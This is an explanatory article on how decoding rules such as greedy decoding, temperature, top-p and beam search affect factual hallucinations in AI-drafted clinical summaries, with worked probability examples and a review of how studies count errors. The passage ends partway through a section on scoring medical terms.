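# Decoding strategy and factual hallucination in AI summaries of clinical text

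## Hallucinations in clinical summaries and how a model chooses its words

Hospitals have begun to use large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft summaries of medical records. These summaries sometimes contain hallucinations, which are statements that the record contradicts or does not support.

A language model writes a summary by computing, at each step, a probability for every possible next word. A separate rule, the decoding strategy, then picks one. Given the same record, the same model may write a different summary under a different strategy, possibly with a wrong drug or date that the first did not have. Anyone choosing a strategy will want to know how many of these errors it can prevent.

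### What counts as an error

Take an invented case. A hospital doctor writes this note:

> 68-year-old woman, fever and cough for three days. Chest X-ray: pneumonia in the right lower lobe; also a 9 mm nodule in the left upper lobe. Levofloxacin for five days, fever gone by day 2. Stopped lisinopril, blood pressure low. Home today. Chest CT in three months to recheck the nodule.

A model turns it into four sentences:

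> A 68-year-old woman came to hospital with pneumonia in the left lower lobe. She took levofloxacin for five days and her fever went away. Her doctors stopped her lisinopril because her blood pressure was low. She will see a cardiologist in two weeks.

The summary reads well, and its two middle sentences are correct, but its first sentence puts the pneumonia in the wrong lung. This is a **contradicted statement**, one that conflicts with the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) calls it an intrinsic hallucination because it misuses material from the source. The word "left" is in the note, but it describes the nodule.

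The mention of the cardiologist appointment is an **unsupported statement**, or extrinsic hallucination, because the source neither states nor implies it. The note does not rule the appointment out, and someone may have booked it, but a reader who has only the note has no grounds for believing so.

The summary also lacks the chest CT. This is an **omission**, a clinically relevant fact in the source that is missing from the summary. Omissions need a separate count because every summary leaves things out and only some of them matter. **Faithfulness** is the degree to which the source supports everything in a summary, so a perfectly faithful summary could still omit the one test that might catch a cancer early.

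All of this applies to **abstractive** summaries, which use new wording. Extractive summaries are made of whole sentences copied from the source, which leaves far less opportunity for hallucination.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality* does not count paraphrase, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucination. The annotation rules in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) also allow a simplification if it stays close to the record and helps the patient understand. The rules for names are stricter. If the record mentions an EEG but no department, a sentence saying that the "Neuro Epilepsy Service" evaluated the EEG is an error, even if it is likely to be true.

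A statement in a summary can be true even if it is missing from the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls this a factual hallucination and accepts that it could improve the summary. For example, a model might add a minister's first name to a summary of a news story, or add to a clinical summary that levofloxacin is an antibiotic. But a model could not have learned in training whether a particular patient has an appointment with a cardiologist, because that is not general knowledge.

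Real examples closely resemble the invented ones. Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, had several open models summarise discharge reports from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified American hospital records. In one summary, Qwen2.5 wrote that a patient was 45 years old, although the report gave no age. In another, Falcon wrote that the patient was on antibiotics for 24 hours, when doctors had observed him *off* antibiotics for more than 24 hours. Falcon also recommended a biopsy that the hospital had already rescheduled.

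The invented age is probably due in part to de-identification, which leaves blanks where ages and names used to be. A model that produces fluent prose tends to fill them. Reviewers in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* found that a GPT model had similarly filled a redacted gap with "headache". A live record would not have that gap, so some of the errors that researchers count may not occur in a hospital. Other errors in the same study would, such as the GPT summaries' inclusion of follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that appeared nowhere in the doctor's note.

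Papers define "hallucination" differently. Das and colleagues class a missing liver test as a "faithfulness hallucination", and *Large language models in healthcare* lists clinically consequential omission as one type of hallucination. The published version of the emergency study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counts omissions separately, uses "hallucination" only for unsupported statements, and calls contradicted ones "inaccuracy". *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* checks generated discharge instructions against a human-written version, while the other studies check against the source. Under that definition, a true statement from the record counts as a hallucination if the human writer left it out. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

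### What the summaries are for

Clinical summaries come in several forms with different readers. A *hospital course* describes what happened during a stay for the next doctor. *Discharge instructions* are plain-language directions for the patient to follow at home. A *radiology impression* is the short conclusion that follows the detailed findings of a scan, and is often the only part a busy clinician reads. A *visit note* summarizes a conversation between doctor and patient.

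Clinical summaries also differ in how much they compress their sources. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assembled test sets for a system that flags suspect sentences. In these sets, the findings of a chest X-ray were about 8 sentences long, a visit conversation was 52, the notes behind a hospital-course summary were 115, and those behind a full discharge summary were almost 360. The X-ray summaries were a little over half as long as their sources. The discharge summaries were a tenth as long, which leaves much more room for omission.

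Discharge summaries report what happened and also set out what should happen next. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to break 200 doctor-written discharge summaries into 33,522 facts and look for each one in the earlier notes from the same admission. The model found support for only 18.8% of them. The doctors did not necessarily make up the rest, since some came from the patient or from decisions made on the day of discharge. The check also required direct support, so it rejected reasonable inferences from the notes.

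The document's format calls for a follow-up plan, but the notes in the model's input may not contain one, in which case any plan the model writes is a guess.

Other people then act on the summary. *General practice follow-up after hospital discharge in older adults* (Klepacz, Long and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of 263 patients aged 65 or over at seven English general practices. The discharge summaries for 160 of them contained 551 requests for the practice, including 384 medication changes: 266 drugs to start, 76 to stop and 42 doses to adjust. The practices failed to complete 50 of the requests, and seven patients came to harm, five of whom went back into hospital. One spent 12 days there with anaemia after nobody reviewed a blood test.

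Those failures happened in the practices and did not involve AI, but they give an idea of what can happen when a line is lost. A practice cannot order a blood test that is missing from the summary, and it may well prescribe the wrong drug if the summary lists one.

Naming the wrong side of the body is often a one-word error. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* reports that writing left for right in a radiology report can lead to surgery on the wrong side, with examples including an amputation and the removal of a patient's only working kidney. Errors in severity can also affect care. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians who tried a chart-summary tool built into their record system found that it had changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of the aortic valve to "severe", which could lead a doctor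 to choose the wrong treatment.

A summary can also both omit a fact and contradict it. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) had models write impressions for reports on mechanical thrombectomy, which removes a clot from a brain artery during a stroke. In one case, the patient had bled during the procedure. None of the models mentioned the bleed, and they added that there had been no complication.

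The reported rate of such errors depends heavily on the setting and on what is counted. The figures Bedi and colleagues collect range from 1–2% in controlled note generation to 42% of summaries with at least one hallucinated statement.

### From probabilities to text

A model processes text as **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary may hold 50,000 of them. At each step, the model computes a score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The decoding strategy picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the decoding strategy picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

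Write $x$ for the source document and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the summary. The probability of the whole summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the source and on all the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1},\, x)$$

In the formula, each token becomes part of the condition for every token after it. Once a summary contains "pneumonia in the left", the model computes the next probabilities for a text about the left lung. The product also shrinks as the text grows, because every factor is at most 1. A summary of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.005, so long texts look improbable simply because of their length.

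The formula holds for both types of model in the research on summaries. In an **encoder–decoder model**, the encoder processes the whole source, relating each token to those before and after it, and the decoder then writes the summary from the result. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), engineers designed such models for translation and summarisation, where input and output are separate texts. A typical example is BART-large, the main model in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It has 406 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the study used versions that other researchers had trained on different collections of news articles.

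Most current **large language models** have only a decoder. The instruction, patient record and summary form one sequence, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. These models have billions of parameters and summarise in response to the instruction. Llama-3.3-70B, which Bedi and colleagues and Dua and colleagues both used, has more than 170 times as many parameters as BART-large.

Size and training probably matter more here than architecture. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, trained both designs at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. After instruction training, the encoder–decoder models did as well as the decoder-only models or better on various tasks. A finding about decoding on a small news summariser may not hold for a model 170 times larger that has never trained on that task.

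### Rules that pick one token at a time

Suppose a model has written "pneumonia in the" and the vocabulary contains just five tokens. Their probabilities are 0.55 for "right", 0.25 for "left", 0.12 for "lower", 0.05 for "upper" and 0.03 for "middle".

**Greedy decoding** takes the most probable token at every step. Here it writes "right" every time, as long as the probabilities stay the same. Dua et al. and Bedi et al. both ran their summarisers at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding.

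**Sampling** draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In the example, it writes "right" 55 times in 100 and "left" 25 times. The reasons for using it come from research outside medicine. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had the language model GPT-2 continue passages of web text. Rules that sought the most probable text repeated the same phrase over and over. Unrestricted sampling drifted into nonsense, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together carry enough probability for one of them to come up regularly. Most of the rules below are meant to keep some randomness while excluding those unlikely tokens.

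**Temperature** changes the probabilities before the draw. The program divides every score by a number $T$ and then applies the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. At $T = 0.5$ the power is 2, so the probability of "right" rises from 0.55 to about 0.79, which is its square (0.3025) divided by the sum of all five squares (0.3828).

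**Top-k sampling** keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws the next token from them. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used it with $k = 10$ to write stories while avoiding very unlikely words. The paper's reasoning was that a model never sees such mistakes in training and so continues badly from them. A fixed $k$ is a weakness because ten candidates are too few where hundreds of words would fit and too many where only one is right.

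Holtzman and colleagues proposed **top-p sampling**, or nucleus sampling, to address this problem. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the number of tokens kept depends on the shape of the distribution. With $p = 0.9$, it keeps three tokens in the example, because the first two total only 0.80 and the third brings the total to 0.92.

**Min-p sampling** (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024, *Turning Up the Heat*) multiplies the highest token probability by a base value, usually between 0.05 and 0.1, and discards every token whose probability is below the result. In this example, a base value of 0.1 gives a cutoff of 0.055, so "upper", at 0.05, falls just below it and three tokens remain. A base value of 0.05 lowers the cutoff to 0.0275, and all five tokens remain.

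Min-p is meant for high temperatures. In one example, a sentence about rainbows, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% as the next word. At a temperature of 3 this drops to 34.4%, and top-p still lets the model choose "water" or "moisture", while min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight". At temperatures from 0 to 0.5, min-p and top-p scored about the same. Those tests used science and mathematics questions rather than clinical summaries, but they suggest that someone who already keeps the temperature low has little to gain from switching to min-p.

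**Eta sampling** starts from a theory of where the tail comes from. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that training punishes a model severely for giving almost no probability to a word that then turns up, so the model hedges by spreading a little probability over everything. Their rule tries to remove the hedge and nothing else. It discards tokens with a probability at or below

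$$\eta = \min\left(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\, e^{-h}\right)$$

where $h$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.0009. In the example the cutoff is 0.0009 and all five tokens stay. The second term takes over only in very flat distributions, where it lowers the cutoff further, so that a word like "The" can keep its thousands of possible successors.

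The table gives the chance of each token under these settings.

| Rule | right | left | lower | upper | middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sampling | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
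| Min-p, base 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The "left" column shows that top-k, top-p and min-p all make the wrong lung *more* likely than plain sampling does, because they redistribute the probability of the discarded tokens among those that remain. Truncation protects against absurd words, but not against plausible errors such as the wrong side, a wrong dose or a drug that the patient never took.

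People often combine these rules, usually applying temperature first and then truncation, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to one setting. Presacan, Nik and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* by holding the temperature at 1 while they tested the other sampling rules.

**Contrastive search** also chooses one token at a time, but without randomness. In *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, Su, Lan and colleagues (2022) take the most probable tokens, typically 3 to 10, and subtract from each one's probability a penalty for resembling the text so far. The penalty is based on the highest similarity between the model's internal representation of the candidate and that of any earlier token. A weight $\alpha$ balances probability against this penalty, and at $\alpha = 0$ the method is greedy decoding.

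The penalty is meant to stop repetition, but in Su and colleagues' definition the earlier text includes the prompt. In a decoder-only model the prompt contains the patient record, so the penalty would fall on words similar to those in the record. *Contrastive decoding against the source* has a similar name but works in the opposite direction, favouring tokens that become more probable when the model has the source document in its input.

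### Rules that compare whole texts

Greedy decoding never revises a word it has chosen, even if every possible next word is a poor one. **Beam search** reduces this risk by keeping $B$ partial texts at once, where $B$ is the beam width. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. At each step, the program extends every partial text with every token in the vocabulary, ranks the results by total probability, and keeps the best $B$. At the end, it returns the most probable complete text it found. With a beam width of 1, this is greedy decoding.

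In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider beam search a good fit for tasks with fairly predictable output length, such as summarisation. Summarisation is also less prone to the loops that Holtzman and colleagues saw in free continuation, because the source document limits what the summary can be about.

The surviving texts in a beam tend to be near-copies that differ in their last few words. **Diverse beam search** splits the beam into groups, for instance six texts into three groups of two. The first group proceeds as usual. The search penalizes each later group for choosing tokens that earlier groups chose at the same step, which pushes the groups toward different wording. This is useful when a second program will choose among the candidates, because it gives that program more varied texts to choose from.

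Two steps are enough for beam search and greedy decoding to part ways. Suppose the summary has reached "She will", and the model gives "see" a probability of 0.6 and "have" 0.4. Many people could follow "see", so its best continuation, "cardiology", has a probability of only 0.4. After "have" almost everything points to "CT", at 0.9. (Treat each as a single token.) Greedy decoding takes "see" and then "cardiology":

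$$0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$$

Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both openings alive, and finds

$$0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$$

Beam search returns "She will have CT", which is more probable and, in the hypothetical case at the start, also correct. It is correct only by luck, because beam search ranks texts by the model's probabilities and never checks them against the note. If "cardiology" and "CT" were swapped in the example and the probabilities stayed the same, beam search would return the invented appointment, also with a probability of 0.36. A more probable text is not necessarily more accurate, because the probabilities reflect what usually gets written as well as what this patient's record contains.

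The most probable text is not always better in other respects either. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) describes a slow search method for machine translation that always finds the most probable output. Beam search had missed that output for more than half of the sentences, which was often fortunate because the most probable translation was frequently empty.

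## Why the decoding rule can prevent some errors and fix others in place

A decoding rule chooses each word using the probabilities the model assigns. Sometimes the model gives the right word a high probability, but a random draw picks a wrong one. At other times, a wrong word is the most probable. A less random rule prevents the first kind of error but makes the second kind more frequent.

### Small risks add up

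Suppose a discharge summary contains 20 tokens that each carry a fact, such as a dose or a date. For each, the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to the right value and 0.02 to a single wrong value. Sampling at temperature 1 gets all 20 right with a probability of $0.98^{20}$, or about 0.67. About 33% of summaries therefore contain at least one error, even though each fact has only a 2% chance of being wrong.

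Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling them, which cuts the risk per token from 2% to about 0.04%:

$$\frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2 + 0.98^2} \approx 0.0004$$

Over 20 tokens, that comes to an error in about 0.8% of summaries. Greedy decoding reduces this to zero. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ does too, because the right value alone has a probability above 0.9, so no other token stays in the set.

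This calculation treats each fact as a two-way choice and the 20 draws as independent. Real errors are probably not independent, since each token changes the probabilities of later tokens. The chance of at least one error is still 33% if each fact has a 2% risk of error when all earlier facts are correct, because that chance depends only on whether a first error occurs. The number of errors after the first may differ.

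### When the wrong word is the most probable

If the model gives the wrong value for a fact a probability of 0.55 and the right value 0.45, sampling at temperature 1 produces the wrong value 55% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the error rate to about 60%, and greedy decoding produces the wrong value every time.

| Rule | Summaries with at least one error, 20 facts at 2% risk each | Error rate on one fact at 55% risk |
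|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 93% | 53% |
| Temperature 1 | 33% | 55% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 7% | 57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.8% | 60% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

A real summary will contain facts of both kinds. A summary with the 20 near-certain facts and the one doubtful one averages 0.95 errors at temperature 1 and exactly 1 under greedy decoding. At temperature 0.5 the average is 0.61, lower than either.

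The example is somewhat unfair to greedy decoding, though, because it assumes that the most probable value is wrong. Over many facts with a 55–45 split, the most probable value will sometimes be right. If it is wrong for a share $q$ of them, greedy decoding errs at a rate of $q$, while sampling at temperature 1 errs at a rate of

$$0.55\,q + 0.45\,(1 - q)$$

Greedy decoding does worse than random sampling only when $q$ is above one half, meaning that the model's first choice is wrong more often than right. The same threshold applies to any other split between two values. The first choice can easily be wrong that often when the source does not contain the fact at all.

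### Learning to fill in missing details

King, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, traced many such errors to training. They studied BART on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by the journalists. In one summary, the journalist wrote that Cheltenham Town had signed the striker Brian Graham on a free transfer, but the article did not mention his first name, his position or the lack of a fee. BART's summary called him Scott Graham, a midfielder on loan.

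In a sample of 43 summaries about player signings, 88% gave the player's position, so BART had learned that such summaries normally include it. King and colleagues explain that, under a simplifying assumption, the most probable summary includes a detail whenever the best guess at it is more probable than omitting it, even if that guess is quite unlikely. For example, if 12% of summaries omit the position and the best guess is "midfielder" at 30%, the summary will say "midfielder", although by the model's own estimate this is wrong 70% of the time.

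The same reasoning applies to follow-up appointments. *What's in a Summary?* (2021) cites research in which between 2% and 43% of discharge summaries lacked a follow-up plan. Suppose the model gives a 30% probability to no appointment and 7% to an appointment at each of ten clinics. The most probable complete text then has no appointment, and beam search could find it. Greedy decoding would still invent an appointment if all ten versions open with the same words, because their combined probability is 70% at the step where it chooses between an appointment and none. Sampling would invent one in 70% of summaries. But if a cardiology appointment alone has a 40% probability, beam search would invent that appointment every time.

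Training data contains many of these unsupported details. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* reports that annotators found hallucinations in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries of 500 XSum articles. Most were statements the articles didn't support, but they were presumably true, since the journalists knew the story. Four models trained on XSum hallucinated in a similar share of their summaries, 73% to 79%, but over 90% of the most faithful model's hallucinations were false.

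Imitation does not explain all of the errors, however. Contradicted statements appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' summaries and 17–20% of the models', so the models must also have distorted information from the articles. XSum is also an extreme case. King and colleagues checked small samples by hand and found that the source did not support 17.8% of the words in XSum summaries, compared with 1.6% in CNN/Daily Mail, another news collection.

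Hospital records look more like XSum. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) compared doctors' hospital-course summaries from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, with the earlier notes from each stay. Only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures in the summaries appeared in the notes. An automatic check classed 59% of the sentences as unsupported. In one, a patient received Robitussin with codeine for a cough, but the matching notes mentioned only the cough. The check is strict, and 15% of the sentences it rejected contained no unsupported medical term but resembled the notes too little. Even so, a model trained on these summaries will learn to name a cough medicine even when the notes don't mention one.

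Large language models that summarise on instruction may not have been trained on such pairs, but they also add details. Dua and colleagues ran two 70-billion-parameter models, one general and one specialised for medicine, at temperature 0. By their check, the notes did not support 35% of the general model's facts and 36% of the medical model's. Some of these will be reasonable inferences. Sampling cannot have caused the rest, because a model does not sample at temperature 0.

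### Uncertainty and overconfidence

A model's next-token probabilities may be more spread out when it is guessing. In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) measured next-token entropy on the 500 annotated XSum summaries. For BART, it averaged 3.1 at the first token of a hallucination and 2.4 at supported tokens. Assuming natural logarithms, these values are equivalent to even choices among about 23 and 11 tokens. A smaller model showed the same pattern, at 4.2 and 3.7.

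Journalists wrote these summaries, so the figures show that BART's predictions were less certain where the article lacked the answer, but not what BART would have written there. Van der Poel and colleagues hypothesize that when a model is uncertain, it favors words that were common in training, and that a search for the most probable text then keeps them. They later built a decoding method on this idea. Consistent with the hypothesis, King and colleagues found that BART used common phrases even more often than the journalists' summaries did.

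High entropy also allows a wrong word to rank first without being very probable. When 23 candidates are about equally likely, the top one may have a probability of only 6%. Greedy decoding will choose it every time, while sampling will usually choose another, which may well be wrong too.

Chat models may show less uncertainty when they are wrong. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after further training to follow instructions. They counted wrong answers in which the average probability per token was at least 0.95. The base models gave between 38 and 104 of these, and the instruction-trained versions between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

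Huang and colleagues then drew ten new answers to each of those questions at a temperature of 0.7. In 68% of cases, the same false answer kept coming back. At such high probabilities, sampling hardly differs from greedy decoding. The questions came without a source document, and a model with the patient's record in its input should make fewer errors of this kind. But hospitals use instruction-trained models, so raising or lowering the temperature may have little effect on errors like these.

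### How one wrong word leads to others

Once a wrong token is in the text, the model generates everything after it as if that token were right. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before any reasoning, and then justified that answer. Asked whether 9677 is a prime number, GPT-4 answered that it was not, falsely claiming that it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately, GPT-4 recognised that 13 is not a factor. In new conversations, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false justifications as wrong, and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own.

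A third of the questions were closer to summarisation because the prompt contained all the facts. Each prompt listed 12 flights between cities, and the question was whether a certain trip was possible. The right answer was always no. When GPT-4 answered yes, it supported the answer with flights that were not on the list. A summary could go wrong in the same way. Once it contains "She will see a cardiologist", a reason for the visit is a natural next phrase, even though the record contains no such reason.

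Adding randomness by raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 did not help, as both models made about as many errors as under greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues also argue that top-k and top-p sampling would not help, because they narrow the choice of first word and so can only make the model more likely to commit to an answer immediately.

Beam search might in principle avoid a false opening, because it keeps several openings under consideration. It did so in the earlier two-step example, but only because "cardiology" had a probability of 0.4. If that probability were 0.8, the invented appointment would score $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, more than the scan's 0.36, and beam search would keep the error. It drops a false opening only if the text that follows becomes improbable. Snowballing makes this less likely, since a false opening makes the false details that follow more probable. Zhang and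 colleagues could not test beam search because OpenAI's interface did not offer it.

### Can a low temperature cause hallucinations?

Researchers disagree about whether favouring the most probable words increases or reduces hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of causes and remedies, lists greedy decoding, beam search and low-temperature sampling among the things that can increase it. In the survey's example, the decoder picks "doctor" in a biography because it is more probable than the correct "lawyer", and the rest of the life story follows from that error. Studies of summarisation mostly suggest the opposite. Wan and colleagues, for example, found that beam search produced more faithful news summaries than sampling.

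The biography is a sound example of a wrong value at the top of the list, and greedy decoding would repeat it every time. But the survey's general claim has little support. Its evidence that these decoding rules cause harm comes mainly from two papers already discussed: the machine translation study in which the most probable output was often empty, and the work by Holtzman and colleagues on repetitive text. Neither counted unsupported statements in summaries. The survey's claim would hold for summaries only if the model's first choice were wrong more often than right on the facts in doubt. That is plausible for details missing from the record, but much less so for a dose or a date that is in it.

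Other recent work finds that temperature does little to increase or reduce errors. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses, argues that a low temperature makes outputs more repeatable but cannot correct a false association the model has learned. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of difficult multi-turn conversations, some about medical guidelines, found that temperature had a negligible effect.

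Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, seems at first to support the survey. The study tested 35 open models at four temperatures on questions about supplied documents. Some questions were about things not in the documents, so any specific answer was an invention. In 53% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, the rate of invention was lowest at a temperature above zero. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

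But temperature 0 was one of four settings tested, along with 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. If temperature made no difference, it would have come out best about 25% of the time, so 47% was better than chance. The differences were also small. On the shortest documents, overall accuracy typically varied by about 2 percentage points between a model's best and worst temperature. On long inputs, however, models were more likely to fall into endless repetition at temperature 0, in the worst case 48 times as often as at temperature 1. That could matter for a long hospital record.

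A direct test on summaries would use the same model and the same patient records. For each record, the model would write one greedy summary and perhaps 20 sampled ones, and clinicians would mark errors and omissions without knowing how each summary was decoded. Chance errors should appear in one or two of the samples but not in the greedy summary, while errors that greedy decoding fixes in place should appear in the greedy summary but not in many of the samples. If the survey is right about summaries, the greedy ones will contain more errors than the average sample.

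## How studies count factual errors in medical summaries

Studies have to count errors to tell whether one decoding strategy causes fewer of them than another. The same summaries can have an error rate of 2% or 100%, depending on how a study counts.

### Errors per summary, per sentence and per fact

Suppose a summary has 20 sentences that state 60 facts, and one of the facts is wrong. The error rate is then 100% of summaries, 5% of sentences or 1.7% of facts. A paper may correctly report any of these figures.

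Error rates per summary also rise with length, because each extra sentence can contain an error. A decoding strategy that produces longer summaries will therefore have a higher error rate per summary, even if its sentences are just as accurate.

Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, counted the same errors in several units. An encoder–decoder model had written hospital-course summaries for 29 admissions of patients with HIV. The researchers highlighted about 27 items in each summary, such as a diagnosis, a drug or a follow-up plan, and six clinicians checked the items against the notes.

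| Error | Per summary | Per sentence | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | 2.86 | 0.34 | 11% |
| Missing detail | 0.93 | 0.11 | 3% |
| Not in the notes | 1.03 | 0.12 | 4% |
| Any error | 4.83 | 0.57 | 18% |

A wrong detail is roughly a contradicted statement, and an item that is not in the notes is an unsupported statement. A missing detail is an omission that makes an item misleading. The clinicians found no error in 82% of the items, but the summaries averaged almost five errors each, so most summaries probably contained at least one.

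In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to split hospital-course summaries into short claims, which produced 2.2 times as many units as splitting them into sentences. Short claims are less likely than sentences to be partly right and partly wrong, but the splitting can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests and said that they showed no sign of heart or lung disease or of an infection around the eye. The model turned this into a claim that a heart ultrasound had found no infection around the eye, which that test cannot detect.

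For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, annotators marked the exact words that were wrong in 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by models. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) asked experts only whether a summary contained a hallucination, so a summary with one invented fact gets the same score as a summary with ten.

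### Severity and disagreement

Some studies also grade errors by severity. In Adams and colleagues' study, clinicians called an error critical if it could harm the patient's present or future treatment. They rated 57% of the wrong details and 37% of the missing details as critical. The distinction between minor and critical errors was subtle, and the clinicians' reasons were usually specific to the patient. Wan and colleagues used a similar scale for news summaries. Three crowd workers rated each summary as having a major error, a minor error or no error, and the final rating was the one the majority chose.

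Clinicians often disagree about whether a statement is an error. In Chung and colleagues' study, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements, and three clinicians checked each statement. On short claims from machine-written summaries, they agreed 88.5% of the time. For statements that at least one clinician marked "not supported", agreement was only 31–34%, hardly better than chance.

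Part of that drop comes from the selection, which leaves out every statement that all three clinicians accepted. Agreement would still have been high if they had usually spotted the same errors, but when one clinician objected, the other two often did not. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, calls for at least two independent experts per review. A small difference in error counts between two decoding strategies could easily be less than the difference between two reviewers' counts.

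### How much inference to allow

Whether a statement in a summary counts as a hallucination depends on the instructions given to the person or program checking it. For example, a checker might or might not be told to count "lisinopril" as an error when the patient said "Zestril", a brand name for the same drug. The same is true of a diagnosis that the doctor never said aloud during the consultation.

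Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, measured how much the checking method affects the hallucination rate. A language model checked notes that another model had written from 100 consultations. When the checker's instructions allowed only what someone had explicitly said, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When the instructions also allowed synonyms and reasonable medical inferences, and the checker had a database of medical terms, the rate for the same notes fell to 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%.

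The strict checker had rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", which was clearly unreasonable because the two words mean the same thing. But the lenient checker also accepted a plan to consider referring the patient to a stomach specialist, on the grounds that such a referral is standard care. Nobody had mentioned a referral, and a colleague reading the note would think that the doctor had planned it. The paper's sample note also gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years. In the transcript, he says only that he smoked for about 15 years, and nobody mentions his age.

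The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and would benefit from a low figure. Similar averages don't prove that the lenient checker and the human annotators objected to the same statements. Even so, the gap between 35% and 9% is larger than most differences one could expect from changing the decoding strategy. Some researchers choose the strict rule on purpose. For example, the instructions in *AgenticSum* (2026) forbid the checker to use clinical knowledge or plausible inference.

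### Counting medical terms

A simpler method compares lists of medical terms. Mehenni and Zouaq (2024), in *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries*, use software to tag every medical concept in the notes and in the summary. If $N$ is the set of concepts in the notes and $S$ the set in the summary, the hallucination score is the share of the summary's concepts that are missing from the notes:

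$$HS = \frac{|S - N|}{|S|}$$

Suppose the notes mention pneumonia, levofloxacin, metformin and a high HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The summary mentions pneumonia, levofloxacin, metformin, diabetes and asthma. Two of its five concepts are not in the notes, so the score is 40%. Nothing in the notes supports asthma, but a doctor would infer diabetes from the metformin and the high HbA1c. The formula counts both equally because it only checks for matching concepts.

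The adjusted score also accepts any concept in the reference summary, $R$, which a doctor wrote:

$$AHS = \frac{|S - (N \cup R)|}{|S|}$$

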